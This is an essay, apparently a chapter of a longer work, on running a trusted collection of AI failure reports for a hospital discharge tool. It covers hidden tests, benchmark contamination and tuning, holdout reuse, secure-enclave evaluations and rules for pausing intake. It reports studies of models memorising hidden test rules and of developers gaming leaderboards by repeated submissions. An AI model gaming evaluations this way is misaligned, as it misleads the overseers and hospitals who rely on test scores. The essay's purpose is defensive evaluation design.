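Vetting tends to favour people backed by institutions. A university has a legal department to sign the agreement and a security officer to fill in the forms, and it pays its researchers while they wait. A group of patients whose letters omitted medicines has none of this support, but its members may know best which questions to ask. NTIA lists workers and unions alongside researchers and auditors among those who need appropriate access to AI systems.

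Affiliation is also a poor measure of trustworthiness. The UK Biobank data came from recognised research institutions. A lab could drop the affiliation requirement and rely on the training, personal agreement, locked-down desktop and output check that actually protect the records. It could pay for the training, offer remote access, and let a charity or library sponsor people who have no employer to sign for them.

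Some applicants from affected communities do pose a greater risk, even when they are honest, because they may recognise the people involved. A nurse from Eastmoor may recognise the pharmacist's case from details such as the Sunday and the two medication lists, while a professor in another country would know the hospital only as "hospital 17". Ruth's relatives pose the same risk. Excluding these applicants entirely would be unfair, but showing them the full logs could expose the contributor.

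The OpenSAFELY method offers a way around this. A patient group could ask whether the omissions mostly affect older people, and an analyst employed by the trustee could write the program, run it and return a checked answer. The group's members would not need vetting because they would not see any records. The trustee would have to set aside staff time for such requests, or universities' questions would always come first because they arrive with finished code. Patients should also have votes on the panel that approves projects, since a panel of academics may overlook the need to ask what happened to the people who went home without their tablets.

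## Keeping shared cases from becoming training material for suppliers

Researchers in a secure lab may work out why the discharge tool drops medicines, but only the supplier can repair it. To do so, its engineers need the same details that are used to build a hidden test. Once the engineers have those details, passing the test no longer shows that they have repaired the fault, because a patch for apixaban alone would also pass.

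If the trustee has only one case, it should still give that case to the supplier, because a repair that nobody can verify is better than no repair. If the trustee has several cases or can make more, it can give the supplier enough to make the repair and keep others to test whether it worked.

### Two ways to raise a score

Contamination lets a model recall a test's questions or answers. A supplier can also tune a model to a type of test by training it on similar tasks the supplier has written, without seeing the real items. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026), a study from the research groups Xinxu AI and GAIR, calls contamination "benchleaking" and tuning "benchmaxxing".

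Tuning a tool to the test can be useful. Suppose the supplier hears that the trustee tests the tool on patients who change wards, and trains it on thousands of invented patients who do. If the tool then handles such patients correctly in real hospitals, the supplier has fixed the problem. The score misleads only when somebody takes it as evidence of something broader, such as whether the tool's letters are safe in general, because the supplier may have done nothing about other errors, for example those involving allergies.

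Test content can also reach a model unintentionally. *BAITBENCH* (2026) describes three routes: samples from one source end up in both the training and test data, test samples closely resemble training samples, or a developer queries the same test set repeatedly. Searching the training data for exact matches misses paraphrased test content.

All three can happen with failure cases. A nurse on the rehabilitation ward might report the apixaban event to the supplier's help desk while the pharmacist reports it to the trustee. The trustee would then reserve a case the supplier already has. Even if the nurse reports nothing, the supplier's logs may contain the original session because the failure happened on its product. A test based on a real failure therefore needs different details, even if the trustee has never shared the report.

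### What a leak does to the score

Let p be the share of items the tool would get right without help, and c the share of items that have leaked. If the tool always answers leaked items correctly, its score is

score = c + (1 − c)p

With p = 60% and c = 25%, the score is 70%, although the tool is no better. A leak raises the scores of weak tools most. At the same c, a tool with p = 20% scores 40%, while one with p = 90% scores 92.5%.

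A trustee that knew c could work backwards to p, but it seldom does. It needs a reserve of items that the supplier has never seen, and the reserve has to be large. For n independent items, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

With 100 reserved items, the trustee can estimate p = 60% to within about 10 points, and with 400, to within about 5. To detect a leak, the trustee compares the scores on exposed and reserved items, both of which have sampling error. With 100 items in each set, the margin of error on the difference is about 13 points, so chance could explain the ten-point gap in the example. With 400 in each, the margin is 6 or 7 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap.

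Few collections will have 400 separate cases of one fault. The trustee could write ten variants of each of ten cases, but variants of the same case tend to pass or fail together. If the correlation between them is 0.5, the 100 variants give only about as much information as 18 independent items, and the margin of error is more than 20 points.

Even if the repaired tool passes all 30 independent tests, its true failure rate could still be almost 10%. The trustee needs about 300 passes in a row to bring that upper limit down to 1%.

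### How much leaks in practice

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* looked for leaked benchmark items in four public base models, which are trained to continue text but not to follow instructions. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and a question from a benchmark, let it keep writing after its answer, and searched the extra text for other items from the same test set. They counted an item as leaked only if the model wrote out the whole question, any options or context, and the reference answer. They ignored differences in capitalization and spacing but accepted no paraphrases.

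The researchers did this for 20 benchmarks. The table shows leak rates for three of them and each model's average score across all 20 before and after the researchers marked every leaked item as wrong.

| Base model | HumanEval (programming) | OpenBookQA (science) | GSM8K (school maths) | Average before | Average after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1% | 0% | 0.8% | 77.95 | 76.48 |
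| Hy3-preview | 6.7% | 0% | 5.1% | 79.86 | 78.55 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 73.8% | 0% | 4.4% | 80.01 | 75.03 |
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 96.3% | 85.4% | 80.1% | 85.17 | 68.55 |

ERNIE fell from first place to last. After answering one programming problem, it wrote out the next four in the order of the test set, including the misspelling "examble" from the original. This is hard to explain unless the test set was in its training data.

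The lower averages probably exaggerate how much the leaks helped, because a model might have solved some leaked items anyway. ERNIE's GSM8K score fell from 91.21% to 17.21% when leaked items were counted as wrong. The search found leaks for all but 19.9% of the items, so ERNIE must have answered about 86% of the remaining items correctly. Either the leak added only a few points, or ERNIE had also memorised items that the search missed. Finding out which would require new questions. *LLM Olympiad* (Cruz and Aji, 2026) cites an earlier test in which other researchers wrote new problems to match GSM8K, and the accuracy of some models fell by up to 13%.

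The search can also raise false alarms. All four models appeared to leak between 12.6% and 14.4% of WinoGrande, a benchmark made of twin sentences that differ by one word and have opposite answers. A model that sees one twin can write the other without having memorised it. A result of zero doesn't prove that the training data were clean. The search also needs a model that will continue raw text indefinitely, which a finished product like the discharge tool normally won't do.

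The evidence for finished agents is less direct. The same team ran two models on 89 programming tasks and on MaxxBench, Lo and Lo's version of those tasks with altered requirements or starting code. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell 13.3 points, from 75.8% to 62.5%, and Kimi K3.1 Pro fell 15.8 points, from 83.8% to 68.0%. Some of each drop may be because the alterations made the tasks harder.

Kimi K3.1 Pro also stated rules that existed only in hidden tests. One task asked for a four-part harmony in the style of Bach and gave no vocal ranges. When the researchers prompted the model to list its instructions, it gave all four ranges that the hidden test checks. An AI judge found unstated rules of this kind in the model's normal work on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for the earlier Kimi K3. Schaeffer and Räuker, who first reported the problem, found that the newer model kept following a remembered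 rule after they had changed the task to contradict it. A discharge tool that did the same might list apixaban for a patient whose doctor had stopped it.

### Keeping siblings in reserve

The trustee can give the supplier some cases and hold back others that have the same cause but different details. Of its three reports of missing medicines, it could share the apixaban case and keep the epilepsy and insulin cases. If the repaired tool passes the first case and fails the other two, the supplier has probably fixed the problem only for apixaban.

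*GDPevo* (2026), a benchmark that measures whether AI agents learn from experience, shows how closely siblings should resemble each other. It has 24 groups of business tasks, each with five tasks for training and five held back for testing. Its designers found that an agent can improve by copying a template if the training tasks demonstrate the exact procedure in the test. If the two sets are unrelated, a lack of improvement is uninformative because the agent had nothing useful to learn. They therefore specify beforehand what should carry over from training to testing and what will change. For the discharge tool, the two lists and the instruction to continue a medicine should stay, while the drug, wards and wording of the note should change.

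The trustee also needs contrast cases, in which the right answer is the opposite. Suppose the old list contains a blood thinner that a doctor has deliberately stopped. A crude repair that copies everything from the old list would pass all three original cases, but it would also put this drug in the letter, which could cause a serious bleed.

| Supplied case | Reserved siblings | Contrast cases | Likely explanation |
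|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | Fail | Pass | The supplier patched one drug or one wording |
| Pass | Pass | Fail | The tool now copies medicines it should leave out |
| Pass | Pass | Pass | The repair works for this cause, within the margin of error |
| Fail | Fail | Pass | The fault is still there |

The trustee should choose at random which cases to give the supplier. If it handed over the clearest ones, the cases left in reserve would be harder, and a good repair would look incomplete. It should also keep all reports of one event together, so that the supplier doesn't receive the nurse's report while the pharmacist's is held in reserve.

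Reserving siblings can put patients at risk. Insulin may be on a separate chart, for instance, and an engineer who sees only the apixaban case would never learn this. The trustee should therefore run the siblings as soon as the supplier has a repair, give the supplier any that the repaired system fails, and write replacements for those.

### Variants from the pattern

When real sibling cases run out, the trustee can generate variants from the abstracted case, in which each letter should include the medicine on the old list unless a doctor has stopped it. A program can combine 30 medicines, 10 ward changes, 8 wordings of the note and both possible answers to produce 4,800 fictional patients, and work out the right answer for each. A pharmacist needs to check a sample, because some combinations will be medically wrong.

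The trustee should first run the variants on the unrepaired version of the tool. If that version passes them all, the variants no longer contain whatever triggered the fault, so a pass by the repaired version is not evidence that the repair worked.

Variants protect against recall but not against tuning, since all 4,800 belong to one type. Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Strategic Evaluation*, analyse this as a game between an evaluator and a developer. If the evaluator publishes a fixed set of tasks, the developer has no reason to improve at anything else. If the evaluator draws tasks at random from a hidden set, the developer has to prepare for everything it thinks might come up. But each round of testing shows the developer more of what the evaluator likes to test. For a developer that starts with accurate beliefs about which tasks matter in society, they prove that

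loss ≤ 4B × m / (m + N)

The loss is how far the developer's model falls short of the best one for society. Here m is the number of test tasks the developer has seen, N is the number of possible tasks, and B is the largest difference between two models on any task. If there are 1,000 possible tasks and each round reveals 20, the fraction m / (m + N) is 2% after one round, 9% after five and 33% after 25. These figures limit how large the loss can be but don't predict it. Truong and colleagues conclude that the evaluator has to keep adding kinds of task it had missed, because drawing new questions from the same distribution is not enough. New failure reports can supply these tasks.

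### Limiting what repeated tests give away

A supplier can learn about hidden test items from scores alone. Suppose it changes only how its tool handles blood thinners, and the score rises from 60 to 63 out of 100. It can guess that at least three items involve blood thinners, and then try the next class of drug.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) showed in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* how much reusing a holdout, a set of examples kept back for testing, can inflate a score. They generated data with random labels, so no program could predict them better than 50% of the time. They then imitated an analyst who picks features that seem to match the labels and checks each one against a holdout of 10,000 examples. A classifier built from 500 of these features scored over 63% on the same holdout.

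Their remedy, the reusable holdout, reveals as little as possible about the holdout data. The analyst submits a result from the training data, and a program called Thresholdout compares it with the result on the holdout. If the two are within a slightly randomised threshold of each other, the program only confirms the analyst's figure. Otherwise, it returns the holdout result with random noise added. It can do this a fixed number of times before it stops answering. In the experiment, this prevented the false 63%. For the discharge tool, the supplier would submit its score on the cases it was given, and the trustee would reveal the reserve score only if it was clearly different.

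Blum and Hardt's *The Ladder* (2015) describes a related method that suits a public ranking. It releases a new score only when a submission beats the participant's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. The worst-case error grows with the square root of the number of submissions under an ordinary leaderboard, but only with a power of the logarithm of that number under the Ladder. However, *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) notes that a participant can defeat the method by opening a new account for each submission, and that guaranteeing an error of 0.01 would take a million test samples.

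A trustee with 100 items can't rely on such guarantees, so it has to limit the number of tests. It should also count every version a supplier tries. Cruz and Aji cite a finding that one provider tested 27 private variants of a model on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking, before releasing one. If 27 versions, each with a true score of 60%, took independent 100-item tests, the highest score would average about 70% by luck alone, the same ten-point gain as in the leak example.

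Releasing detailed results is riskier than releasing a single score. In *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, Allouah and Duchi (2026) studied rankings with several criteria, where a model can be the best in many ways. They proved that in the worst case, the number of test items needed for reliable results grows exponentially with the number of criteria, up to a limit. They then attacked copies of four language model benchmarks, each with five to ten tasks. When the attacker saw only new records in the overall score, in 48.5% of trials it came first on the reused test but not on fresh items. When it saw task-by-task results for every submission that no earlier one had matched or beaten on every task, this happened in 95.2% of trials.

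These attacks used 2,048 or 32,768 submissions, far more than a trustee would allow. Ordinary reuse has usually done much less harm. Allouah and Duchi cite an analysis of more than a hundred competitions on the website Kaggle that found little evidence of severe overfitting. That is reassuring about human competitors, but an AI agent could prepare thousands of submissions in a weekend. A trustee could allow each supplier four tests a year and report only a pass or fail for each cause, with no breakdown by drug or ward. Suppliers can get that detail from the cases they already have.

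### Rotating and retiring items

Even with these limits, test items become less useful with repeated use. Computerised exams for people use exposure control, which limits how often each question appears, and *Gaming Without an Attacker* (2026) applies the same reasoning to AI systems. Once the system being tested can identify a test item, that item no longer measures what its designers intended.

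If each test reveals its prompts to the supplier, the trustee has to retire every item after one use, so a reserve of 400 items lasts for four tests of 100. The supplier can still study the retired items, and outsiders can check them for mistakes. To see whether the tool has improved, the trustee should run the old and new versions on the same fresh items. Comparing this spring's score with last autumn's would mix up changes in the tool with changes in the test.

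Cruz and Aji propose an exam that combines many of these measures. Developers submit their models before learning the tasks or even what kind of tasks they will be. The organisers publish a hash of the encrypted test, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the file. They run every model under the same conditions and afterwards release the tasks and the scoring program. The discharge tool's supplier would have to commit to the version that hospitals will use, so it couldn't pass with one version and sell another.

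### Testing through the supplier's interface

Freezing the model doesn't keep the test secret if the model runs on the supplier's computers, because the evaluator has to send every prompt to the supplier, which can log it. *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, by Truong, Wang and colleagues, compares this with the SAT, the American college admission test. A computer log can keep every question, whereas students remember only a few.

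A contract can require the supplier to delete the prompts, but the evaluator can't easily check that it did. The supplier can instead give the evaluator a copy of the model. This works for models that anyone can download, but companies are rarely willing to do it with their most valuable ones.

Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe a way for both sides to keep their secrets. It uses a secure enclave, a computer whose chips encrypt everything in memory so that even the owner of the machine can't read it. A test would go like this:

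1. The supplier prepares the model and the code that runs it. The trustee prepares the test items and the scoring code. They agree who will receive the results.
2. One side rents the enclave. It can switch the machine off but gets no other privileges.
3. The enclave produces an attestation, a signed list of hashes that identifies all the software it has loaded. Each side checks the signature against the chip maker's certificate and compares the hashes with those of the software it expects. If anything differs, it sends nothing.
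4. If necessary, the two sides exchange mock versions of the model and the test so that each can write code that works with the other's.
5. Both sides upload their encrypted material, and each reviews and approves the other's code. A side can black out confidential parts if a program confirms that these use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out.
6. The enclave runs the approved code and releases only the agreed result, such as the total score. It then shuts down and destroys the key to its memory.

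An agent would need more preparation than a chatbot. The discharge tool has to query a hospital's record system, so the trustee would have to build a fictional one inside the enclave.

### The Gemini pilot and its limits

Trask and colleagues tried this with Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small commercial model from Google DeepMind. The prompts came from the reserve of AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons, and no model had processed them before. They covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech and self-harm. AVERI, an independent institute, encrypted the prompts and decrypted the model's answers, which its own staff then judged. In a second test, Singapore's AI safety institute used private prompts about content that would be harmful in Singapore.

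Both tests ran on an Nvidia H100 chip in Google's cloud. As far as Trask and colleagues know, this technology had never before protected one organisation's frontier-class commercial model and another's closed benchmark from each other. A 2024 trial with Anthropic and the UK's AI safety institute used GPT-2, an old public model, and a test with five rows. Trask and colleagues published no safety scores for Gemini, so the pilot is evidence that the method works but not that the model is safe. Citing Nvidia engineers, they put the computing overhead at under 5%. Legal agreements and code review were a greater burden than the extra computing.

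The evaluators still had to trust several companies. An enclave's security depends on secret numbers that the manufacturer builds into each chip. If these leak, or if the manufacturer mishandles its certification keys, an attestation no longer proves anything. The design also assumes that the chip maker and the cloud provider won't work together against the user. In the pilot, Google was both the cloud provider and the model's owner, and its services signed and checked the attestation. Outsiders couldn't fully reproduce the operating system from its source code to confirm the hashes.

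The code review was also incomplete because some of the code that runs Gemini is proprietary, and rewriting it with public components would have been too much work. AVERI knowingly accepted that it couldn't inspect all of this code or restrict it to the approved list. The prompts were still much better protected than they would have been in Google's ordinary interface, but part of that protection depended on trusting Google. Half of the paper's 30 authors work at Google, so it would be valuable for outsiders to try to break the system. The pilot also didn't test running a model across many linked machines, which the largest models would need.

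An enclave doesn't prevent or correct mistakes in the test. If the trustee's answer key is wrong, for example, the supplier receives a low score and can't see why.

### The case against secrecy

FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, shows how a hidden test can go wrong. The research organisation Epoch AI announced it in November 2024. Mathematicians who wrote problems signed confidentiality agreements and were told not to discuss the problems by email. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had set a record score, and a new version of the FrontierMath paper acknowledged OpenAI's support. *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, then complained that many contributors had not known of the connection.

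In *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, Epoch AI confirmed that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and had access to them and their solutions. As a further check, Epoch AI was finishing a set of 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive. Epoch AI's contract had kept it from naming OpenAI until shortly before the o3 announcement. It could still have told contributors that an AI company was paying, and it admitted that many didn't know.

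Epoch AI's Tamay Besiroglu wrote under the LessWrong post that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. Several readers replied that OpenAI could still tune its models to the problems without training on them, by testing one experimental model after another and keeping whatever changes raised the score. One contributor doubted that even a written promise would help, because nobody outside OpenAI could check it. Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, believed OpenAI's score was accurate, but said in The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* that Epoch AI couldn't vouch for it until it had tested the model on the reserved problems. None of these accounts contains evidence that OpenAI trained on the problems. The episode still damaged trust, because contributors had worked to keep the problems secret from AI companies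 and OpenAI already had them.

Many of the problems also contained errors, although expert mathematicians had written and vetted them. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. By June, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, the organisation had found errors in 42%, corrected 135 problems and removed 12. Only 12 of the remaining 338 problems are public, so outsiders had little chance to catch the errors earlier.

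Public tests contain mistakes too, but other people can correct them. Cruz and Aji describe how researchers cleaned up GSM8K, a public test of school maths. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 405B made the same number of errors on the original, but Llama made eight times as many as Claude on the corrected version. If GSM8K had been secret, buyers might still think the two models were equally good at school maths.

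Even a hidden test without errors can be unrepresentative, because the trustee's reserve will consist mostly of failures that somebody noticed and dared to report. If nine in ten items concern missing medicines and none concerns wrong doses, a tool can score 95% and still make dangerous dosing errors, and nobody outside the trustee would know why the score was misleading.

Truong and colleagues recommend keeping a test's content private and making its design public. They discuss the SAT, whose operator, the College Board, keeps current questions confidential but publishes what the test is meant to measure and studies of how well it predicts university grades. The US standards institute NIST likewise tests face recognition on images that vendors never see, and publishes detailed results. Truong and colleagues also warn of conflicts of interest when a private company both runs a secret test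 and sells services to the firms it ranks.

A trustee could publish how many reserved items concern each kind of failure, how it determines the right answers, who pays for the tests and who has seen the items. It could pay pharmacists from outside the organisation to check the answer key, and let them publish the error rate. It should also get the contributor's permission before giving a case to the supplier. The FrontierMath mathematicians never had the chance to give or refuse that permission. If the supplier disputes a result, the trustee can show the supplier the item and then retire it. Losing one item is worthwhile if the dispute reveals that the answer key required a drug the doctor had stopped.

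## When to stop taking cases

Editing, vetting and testing make each case safer, but every case a trustee takes still adds risk. If a stranger has a 1% chance of identifying the contributor to each published case, the trustee should expect one contributor to be identified with 100 cases and fifty with 5,000. The risk per case can also rise as the collection grows, because ten reports from one hospital reveal more about it than one does, and a larger collection is a more attractive target for thieves.

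Each new case usually adds less than the one before. The first report of the missing apixaban reveals an unknown fault, and the next two help confirm the cause. The fortieth adds very little, yet the pharmacist who sends it risks as much as Dana Hale did. The trustee should refuse further cases once their risk to contributors outweighs their benefit to patients.

The trustee's staff are badly placed to notice when they should stop taking cases. Their salaries depend on the collection, their funders may judge them by the number of reports, and most of them will believe in the work. After a bad test result, they can say that the sample was odd or that next month's editing rules will solve the problem. They may be right, so they need to decide before the test which result would make them stop. If they publish that rule, contributors can hold them to it.

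### The model from clinical trials

Researchers testing a new drug have the same difficulty, and many of them use a data monitoring committee, a group of outside experts who see the results while the trial is running and advise its sponsor to continue, change or stop. The FDA's *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), a draft revision of guidance from 2006, recommends that members agree to a written charter before they analyse any interim results, and ideally before the first patient enrols. Apart from their fee, members should have no continuing financial relationship with the sponsor or its direct competitors. People known for strong views on the treatment usually shouldn't serve either.

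A committee can recommend stopping because the treatment is harmful, because it clearly works, or because the trial is futile, meaning very unlikely to succeed even if it runs to the end. The FDA usually considers it appropriate to require less proof to stop for harm than for benefit. One old rule for benefit, the Haybittle–Peto boundary, stops a trial early only if chance alone would produce a difference that large at most once in a thousand trials.

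A trustee could appoint a similar committee with a pharmacist, a statistician, a privacy specialist and a patient, none of them paid by a supplier. But a trial committee only makes recommendations, and the sponsor decides. In a failure collection, that would leave the decision with the people who have reasons to keep taking cases. It seems better for a trigger to start a 14-day pause automatically. The trustee's board could lift the pause early only if it published its reasons.

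The committee would also have less evidence than a trial committee does. A trial committee can compare treated patients with a control group, but a trustee has no comparison group of pharmacists who never reported anything, so its triggers have to rely on events and tests.

### Triggers and the people who act on them

The triggers below are proposals, and a collector should adjust the numbers to its size. Each decision-maker should be a named person with a named deputy.

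| Condition | Trigger | Who decides | What stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach | A name or full record reaches one person without permission | Security officer | All intake except emergencies |
| Retaliation | One credible complaint that an employer punished a contributor | Patient or staff representative on the committee | Routine intake |
| Re-identification | Testers name at least 4 contributors in a random sample of 300 cases | Committee's statistician | Publication of cases |
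| Invalid consent | A regulator or outside lawyer finds that the form misdescribed a recipient, use or risk | Privacy specialist | Every use that relied on the form |
| Lost independence | One supplier provides over a fifth of the budget, or suppliers gain a majority of votes | Committee's chair | Intake of full records |
| Lost legal shield | A court or legislature removes a protection the trustee had promised | Outside lawyer | Intake of full records |
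| Backlog | Over 10% of reports are unread after five working days, two weeks in a row | Head analyst | Routine intake |
| Fake reports | Over 5 in a random sample of 100 prove to be fake | Head of verification | Unverified reports and public counts |
| No fixes | None of 30 faults sent to suppliers at least six months ago has led to a repair or a change in hospital practice | Whole committee | New reports of those faults |

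The five working days for reading a report are NASA's standard. A backlog can grow quickly and delay the warnings the collection exists to send. If the analysts can read 40 reports a week and 50 arrive, 100 will be waiting after ten weeks, and the next urgent report will wait two and a half weeks unless somebody spots it sooner.

Retaliation should prompt an investigation as well as a pause, because Eastmoor's managers may have identified the pharmacist from the duty roster without any leak from the trustee. The pause should cover every hospital, because if the trustee refused only Eastmoor's reports, the managers would learn that somebody there had complained.

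Opponents could also set off some triggers on purpose. For example, a supplier that wanted the collection closed could file a few dozen fake reports. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that attackers who know how a reporting scheme works can design attacks that stay out of its reports. Published stopping rules would give them another target, so fake reports should stop only unverified reporting and public counts. An attack would then take the supplier some effort, but verified hospitals could keep reporting.

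The futility rule needs a large enough sample too. If suppliers have repaired none of 12 faults, their true repair rate for such faults could still be as high as 22%, and the committee may just have been unlucky. With none of 30 repaired, the upper limit is just under 10%. Even if none of the 30 were repaired, it may be right to take the cases to a regulator, since a supplier should not be able to end the reporting by ignoring every report.

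### What a clean test can rule out

Suppose testers try to identify the contributors behind 60 cases and fail every time. If the true success rate is p and the attempts are independent, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still compatible with the result at the usual 95% confidence level:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. For 60 attempts, the limit is 3/60, or 5%. In a collection of 5,000 cases with one contributor each, that is 250 people.

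The true number may be zero, but 60 attempts can't show it. Lowering the limit to 1%, or 50 people, takes 300 attempts without a success. Lowering it to 0.1%, or five people, takes about 3,000. At the $1 to $4 per profile that Lermen and colleagues paid, the computing for 300 attempts would cost $300 to $1,200, which a trustee should be able to afford. The trustee can also check whether each attempt named the right person, at least for recent cases whose contributors it can still contact.

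An attempt counts only if the model really tried, so the trustee has to leave out refusals. When Lermen and colleagues tried to re-identify the scientists in 33 of Anthropic's interviews, 22 attempts ended in a refusal or an abstention. If 20 of the trustee's 60 failed attempts were refusals, only 40 count and the limit rises to 7.5%, or 375 people. The limit applies only to attackers like the testers, so it doesn't cover a colleague who has the roster.

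The same interviews illustrate a result that should stop publication. The agent named the scientist correctly in nine of 33 attempts, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 13% to 46%. These scientists were easier to find than most contributors would be, but if a trustee had promised a risk of 1%, that difference would not explain even a rate of 13%.

Most results will be less clear, so the table sets the trigger as low as 4 in 300. A trustee that has promised a rate of at most 1% should see no more than about three successes in 300. If it demanded the usual scientific proof that it had broken the promise, it would wait for seven. If the true rate were 2%, twice what it promised, it would then keep taking cases after 61% of tests. Stopping at four reduces that to 15%.

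The lower trigger causes more false alarms. About 35% of tests would stop a trustee whose true rate is exactly 1%, but only about 1% would stop one whose true rate is 0.3%. Repeated testing adds to the problem, as the FDA warns for clinical trials. With four tests a year, the trustee at 0.3% has a 5% chance of at least one false alarm that year. That is tolerable if an alarm only delays publication for two weeks while somebody runs a larger test.

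### Four earlier stops

In August 2006, AOL released about 20 million searches by some 650,000 users, with a number in place of each username. It withdrew the data after public complaints, but too late to recall the copies already made. The New York Times still named one user, a 62-year-old widow in Georgia, whom reporters had traced from her searches for local services and for people with her surname. AOL dismissed two employees, and its chief technology officer resigned.

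In 2009, Netflix announced a second contest for researchers. It had released anonymous film ratings for the first, and this time it planned to add customers' ages, genders and ZIP codes. Narayanan and Shmatikov had already shown how to identify people in the first dataset, but Netflix went ahead until it faced a lawsuit and questions from the Federal Trade Commission. One plaintiff, a lesbian mother who had not made her orientation public, feared that her ratings would reveal it. Netflix cancelled the contest in March 2010, before releasing the new data, and settled the suit. With a re-identification trigger, it would probably have dropped the plan before announcing it.

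The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) acted on a research result alone. It had published summary data from genetic studies, listing how common each DNA variant was among the people with a disease. In 2008, Nils Homer and colleagues showed that anyone who had a person's DNA profile could work out whether that person was in the group. For each variant j, they calculated

Dⱼ = |Yⱼ − Pⱼ| − |Yⱼ − Mⱼ|

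Here Y is the person's own value (0, ½ or 1, depending on how many of their two copies carry the variant), P is the variant's frequency in the general population, and M is its frequency in the study group. A single variant reveals almost nothing, but if D is clearly positive on average over many thousands of variants, the person is genetically closer to the study group than to the general population. This suggests that they were in the group and therefore have the disease.

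In August 2008, NIH took summary data from genetic studies off its open websites and required researchers to apply for it, though nobody had reported a victim. In 2018, it reopened the summaries for most studies and kept restrictions on the sensitive ones. The stop was quick and partial, but for ten years this caution made researchers apply for data that NIH later judged mostly safe to publish.

England's health service paused a plan to collect patient data before it had collected anything. In May 2021, it announced that it would begin copying patients' records from family doctors on 1 July for planning and research. Doctors and privacy campaigners objected that few patients knew about the plan or the deadline for opting out. More than a million people opted out in about a month. The government postponed the start to September, then in July dropped the date and said collection would not begin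 until patients could opt out at any time and have their data deleted, staff had cleared the backlog of opt-out requests, a secure research environment was ready, and the public had heard about the plan. The health service might have kept many of the people who opted out if it had set those conditions in the spring.

### What a stop costs

Patients can be harmed while a collection is closed. Suppose hospitals write 10,000 letters a day with the discharge tool, and it leaves a needed medicine out of one in 1,000 (the figures are invented). If closing the collection delays a warning by 30 days, hospitals write 300 more faulty letters, and if one in 100 of those causes serious harm, three patients are seriously harmed. Had the trustee stayed open, it might have taken 50 cases in those 30 days. If each had a 1% chance of exposing its contributor, 0.5 contributors would be exposed on average.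 Losing a career is terrible, but on these figures closing does more harm.

The comparison changes if hospitals already know about the fault, because closing the collection to a fortieth report of missing medicines delays no warning. The serious mistake is to miss the first report of a new fault, and with AI agents that report may have to come from a user. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that agents combine tools and data while they run, so the conditions behind a failure may never have existed during testing.

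Continuing to take cases after a breach can also discourage reporting. A pharmacist who reads that the trustee let a colleague's name get out and kept taking cases as before will probably not report the next failure. Pustozerova and colleagues cite the Biological Weapons Convention as a case where fear of exposing trade secrets contributed to under-reporting. A month's pause, if well explained, may therefore bring in more reports over several years than it turns away.

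### Stopping only part of the work

The trustee can usually avoid a complete stop. A trial committee may restrict who can join, lower the dose, drop one group of patients, or tell participants about a new risk and ask for their consent again. The FDA also lists suspending enrolment until the committee resolves an uncertainty.

Each of these has a counterpart for failure cases. If testers mostly identify people from small hospitals, the trustee can stop publishing cases from hospitals with fewer than ten pharmacists. It can also collect fewer details, withhold new cases from its registered members, or tell existing contributors that the risk has grown. The trustee should stop the activity in which the protection failed. If testers trace published summaries, it should stop publishing, but it can still receive reports and warn hospitals privately. If a thief gets into its storage, the trustee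 should stop storing new records.

An emergency channel should stay open during every kind of stop. It would accept only reports of dangers that could hurt someone within days. Each report would include only the product, the version, what went wrong and what hospitals should check. The pharmacist would phone, and a clinician on duty would write a two-sentence warning, read it back to the pharmacist, and send it to hospitals within 24 hours. The clinician would keep no recording or log, and would delete the caller's number after sending the warning.

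The trustee can't run that channel on systems that a thief has just entered. It should arrange in advance for another body, such as the medicines regulator, to take the calls. It should also publish how many calls the channel receives, because staff who dislike a pause will be tempted to treat every report as an emergency.

### Starting again

The committee should write the conditions for restarting at the same time as the triggers for stopping. After a breach, the trustee should reopen only once it has told everyone affected and somebody who didn't build the repair has tested it. After a consent failure, contributors need a corrected form and a real chance to refuse. A trustee that has become dependent on one supplier needs to have secured funding from elsewhere before it reopens.

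The trustee could require a fresh random sample of 300 cases with no successful re-identifications, which brings the upper limit back to 1%. This test is strict, since a trustee whose true rate is only 0.1% would still fail it about one time in four. The trustee could instead allow one success in a sample of about 475, which gives the same limit.

The trustee must not repeat the test until it passes. If the true rate is still 1%, each sample of 300 has a 5% chance of being clean by luck, and the chance of at least one clean result in 14 samples is about 50%. The committee should allow one test for each real change to the editing. If the trustee hasn't met the conditions within six months, the committee should decide whether to close the collection permanently, because during an indefinite pause the records remain stored while fewer and fewer people pay attention to them.

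### What happens to the stored records

Refusing new cases prevents new exposure but doesn't protect contributors whose cases are already stored. When a collection closes, the trustee should first destroy the names and the key shares that could decrypt them. Destroying the key shares also makes encrypted names in forgotten backups unreadable. The exception is any record that a court has ordered the trustee to keep.

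The trustee should keep the technical records for longer. Pustozerova and colleagues note that an attacker can build up a compromise so gradually that six months of logs run out before anyone recognises it. If the trustee has replaced Ruth Ames with an invented patient and removed whatever points to Eastmoor, it can pass the record to another trustee that accepts the same duties. If it can't remove those details, it should ask the contributor or delete the record. Published warnings should stay online, because hospitals may still use the tool.

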